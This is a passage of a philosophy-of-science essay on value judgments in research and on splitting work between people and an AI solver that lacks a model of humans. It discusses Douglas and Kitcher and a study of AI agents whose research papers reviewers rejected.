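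This approach works less well when the choice affects the experiment itself. A two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million when Douglas wrote, so nobody would run it 1,024 times. If 600 versions make dioxin look dangerous and 424 make it look safe, a regulator still has to decide which assumptions to believe. The solver also has to notice that it is making a choice, even when an unexpected ambiguity turns up late in a study.

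Douglas allows two exceptions. The harm of a mistake hardly matters when a mistake is very unlikely, or when it would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on the coherence of atom beams. A proof verified by a checker falls under the first. If the checker has a one-in-a-billion chance of error, people can accept the theorem even if a mistake would be a million times worse than a missed result. Inductive risk is therefore hardly any problem for the division of labor in pure mathematics, though it is a serious one in toxicology.

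### Who decides which questions matter?

Philip Kitcher's argument about significant truths concerns how people choose research problems. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher sympathizes with a chemist who claims only to be working out the structure of a molecule. The structure doesn't depend on anyone's values, but the molecule may have come to chemists' attention because earlier researchers wanted to protect workers from hazardous conditions, and today's chemist may not know this. In *The Third Way* (2002), Kitcher compares science to mapmaking. A map's accuracy is objective, but people decide what it should show and how precisely.

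This division of labor works for a surveyor told to measure the hills, who doesn't need to know whether the map is for hikers or pilots. But researchers keep having to choose questions after a project has begun.

Kitcher represents these choices with a significance graph, in which arrows run from important questions to others that matter because of them. Magnus (2008) gives an example in *Regarding scientific significance*. Before anyone found the bacterium that causes syphilis, researchers studied how the disease varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to its cause. Finding the bacterium made the question of climate and season unimportant. A solver given the question "What causes syphilis?" could have dropped the climate studies by itself, because it would only have needed to recognize that they no longer helped. People would then need to supply only the questions at the top of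 the graph.

They would also have to say how much each one matters, which the graph doesn't show. If next month's work could lead either to a cheaper treatment or to a better understanding of how the bacterium spreads, the solver needs weights to choose between them, or it has to ask.

Kitcher's ideal for distributing research also moves back and forth, in this case between a community and experts. Community members learn about one another's needs and agree on priorities. Experts work out which projects could address those priorities, and the community votes on the projects. After the research, the community decides how to use the results. Kitcher doesn't expect anyone to carry out this procedure in full. A solver without a human model could do part of the experts' work, such as estimating how much computing time a project would need, but people would still have to take part at every stage.

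Some philosophers think certain questions matter for explanation alone. Magnus reports that Bishop and Trout consider the truth about the structure of the world valuable in itself, so physicists had reason to look for the Higgs boson whether or not it would ever be useful. Kitcher used to hold a related view, that significant truths are those that identify nature's own categories or state general principles that unify many facts. If something like this is right, a solver could choose some problems by itself, favoring questions whose answers would explain the most observations with the fewest laws.

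Kitcher gave up that view and now attributes the appeal of such questions to natural curiosity, which depends partly on human abilities and cultures. A Tyrannosaurus skeleton that interests children might not interest the octopus builders. Magnus adds that a truth can't be significant merely because it leads to more truths, since those might be trivial. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same difficulty with usefulness in mathematics.

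This last argument works against counting truths, but less well against explanation. A law that covers both the tides and the planets does more than add to the number of truths, and octopus physicists might want it too. However, Magnus says that Bishop and Trout give no argument for their view. Their view also would not settle how much to spend. As Kitcher points out, equipment, time and talent are limited, so even the purest physics competes with other research. American politicians funded the Human Genome Project at about the time they refused to fund a giant particle accelerator.

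The division of labor doesn't depend on who is right, because people can choose the problems whether or not significance depends on human interests. If it doesn't, they can also leave some of the choices to the solver. But the strong version of the claim is true only if Bishop and Trout are right about at least one field.

### The cost of saying exactly what you want

Suppose a project involves 200 decisions, and 5 percent of them depend on wishes that nobody has stated. One might be whether to double the cost of a material to keep arsenic out of it. The solver can't settle those ten decisions from the facts.

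People don't know in advance which ten these will be, so to foresee them they would have to think through all 200, including many that depend on how earlier ones turn out. They might end up doing much of the project themselves.

They could also let the solver guess. If each decision has two options, a solver picking at random will get all ten right one time in 1,024. A solver that models humans well enough to get each decision right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). So even a solver with a good model of humans needs to ask.

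The remaining option is to refer the ten decisions back to people. If each answer takes a day, this adds ten days. That is a small delay in a three-year drug project but a large one for a system that could otherwise finish in a week.

The solver must first recognize which decisions to ask about, though. It could follow a rule, such as asking whenever the options differ in cost or danger. Suppose the rule catches nine of the ten decisions that matter and also flags a tenth of the other 190. The solver then asks 28 questions and still gets no guidance on one decision that mattered. A broader rule would miss fewer but lead to more needless questions. A human model would be an advantage here, because a colleague who knows the engineer can tell what the engineer would want to be asked about.

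The answers also carry information about people. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the solver learns at most ten bits from ten answers. But if developers train the next solver on the answers from 10,000 such projects, it may get up to 100,000 bits about what people want, and it could begin to build a human model from them. The developers could prevent this by deleting the answers after each project, but people would then have to answer the same questions again.

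### Handing over a whole research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this division of labor, with almost no referrals. They took the main questions from two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each one to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs and more money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

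The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the researchers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

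Only some of these complaints concern unstated wishes. Both papers broke a page limit that the agents had been given, and a statistician who knew nothing of people would also have objected to drawing a broad conclusion from a few small tests. Other complaints were that readers found the papers dense and could not tell what was important in them. Knowledge of people might have helped the agents with those.

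The agents had plenty of such knowledge, however, because they ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model trained on an enormous amount of human text. The study therefore shows that research judgment is difficult, but not how a solver would do without a model of humans. Kirgis and colleagues even suggest that the agents misjudged their time because they had learned from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

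Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and found more realistic data, but it made many of the same mistakes. Newer models may do better. The researchers might also have improved the results by answering a few questions, for instance when the first agent abandoned its other ideas after five hours, but the study didn't test this.

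A solver that had never learned from human text could not have read either question as the researchers wrote it. Someone would first have had to turn each question into a formal problem, with a rule for what counts as a good detector and how much evidence is enough. Writing that rule would have required much of the judgment the agents lacked.
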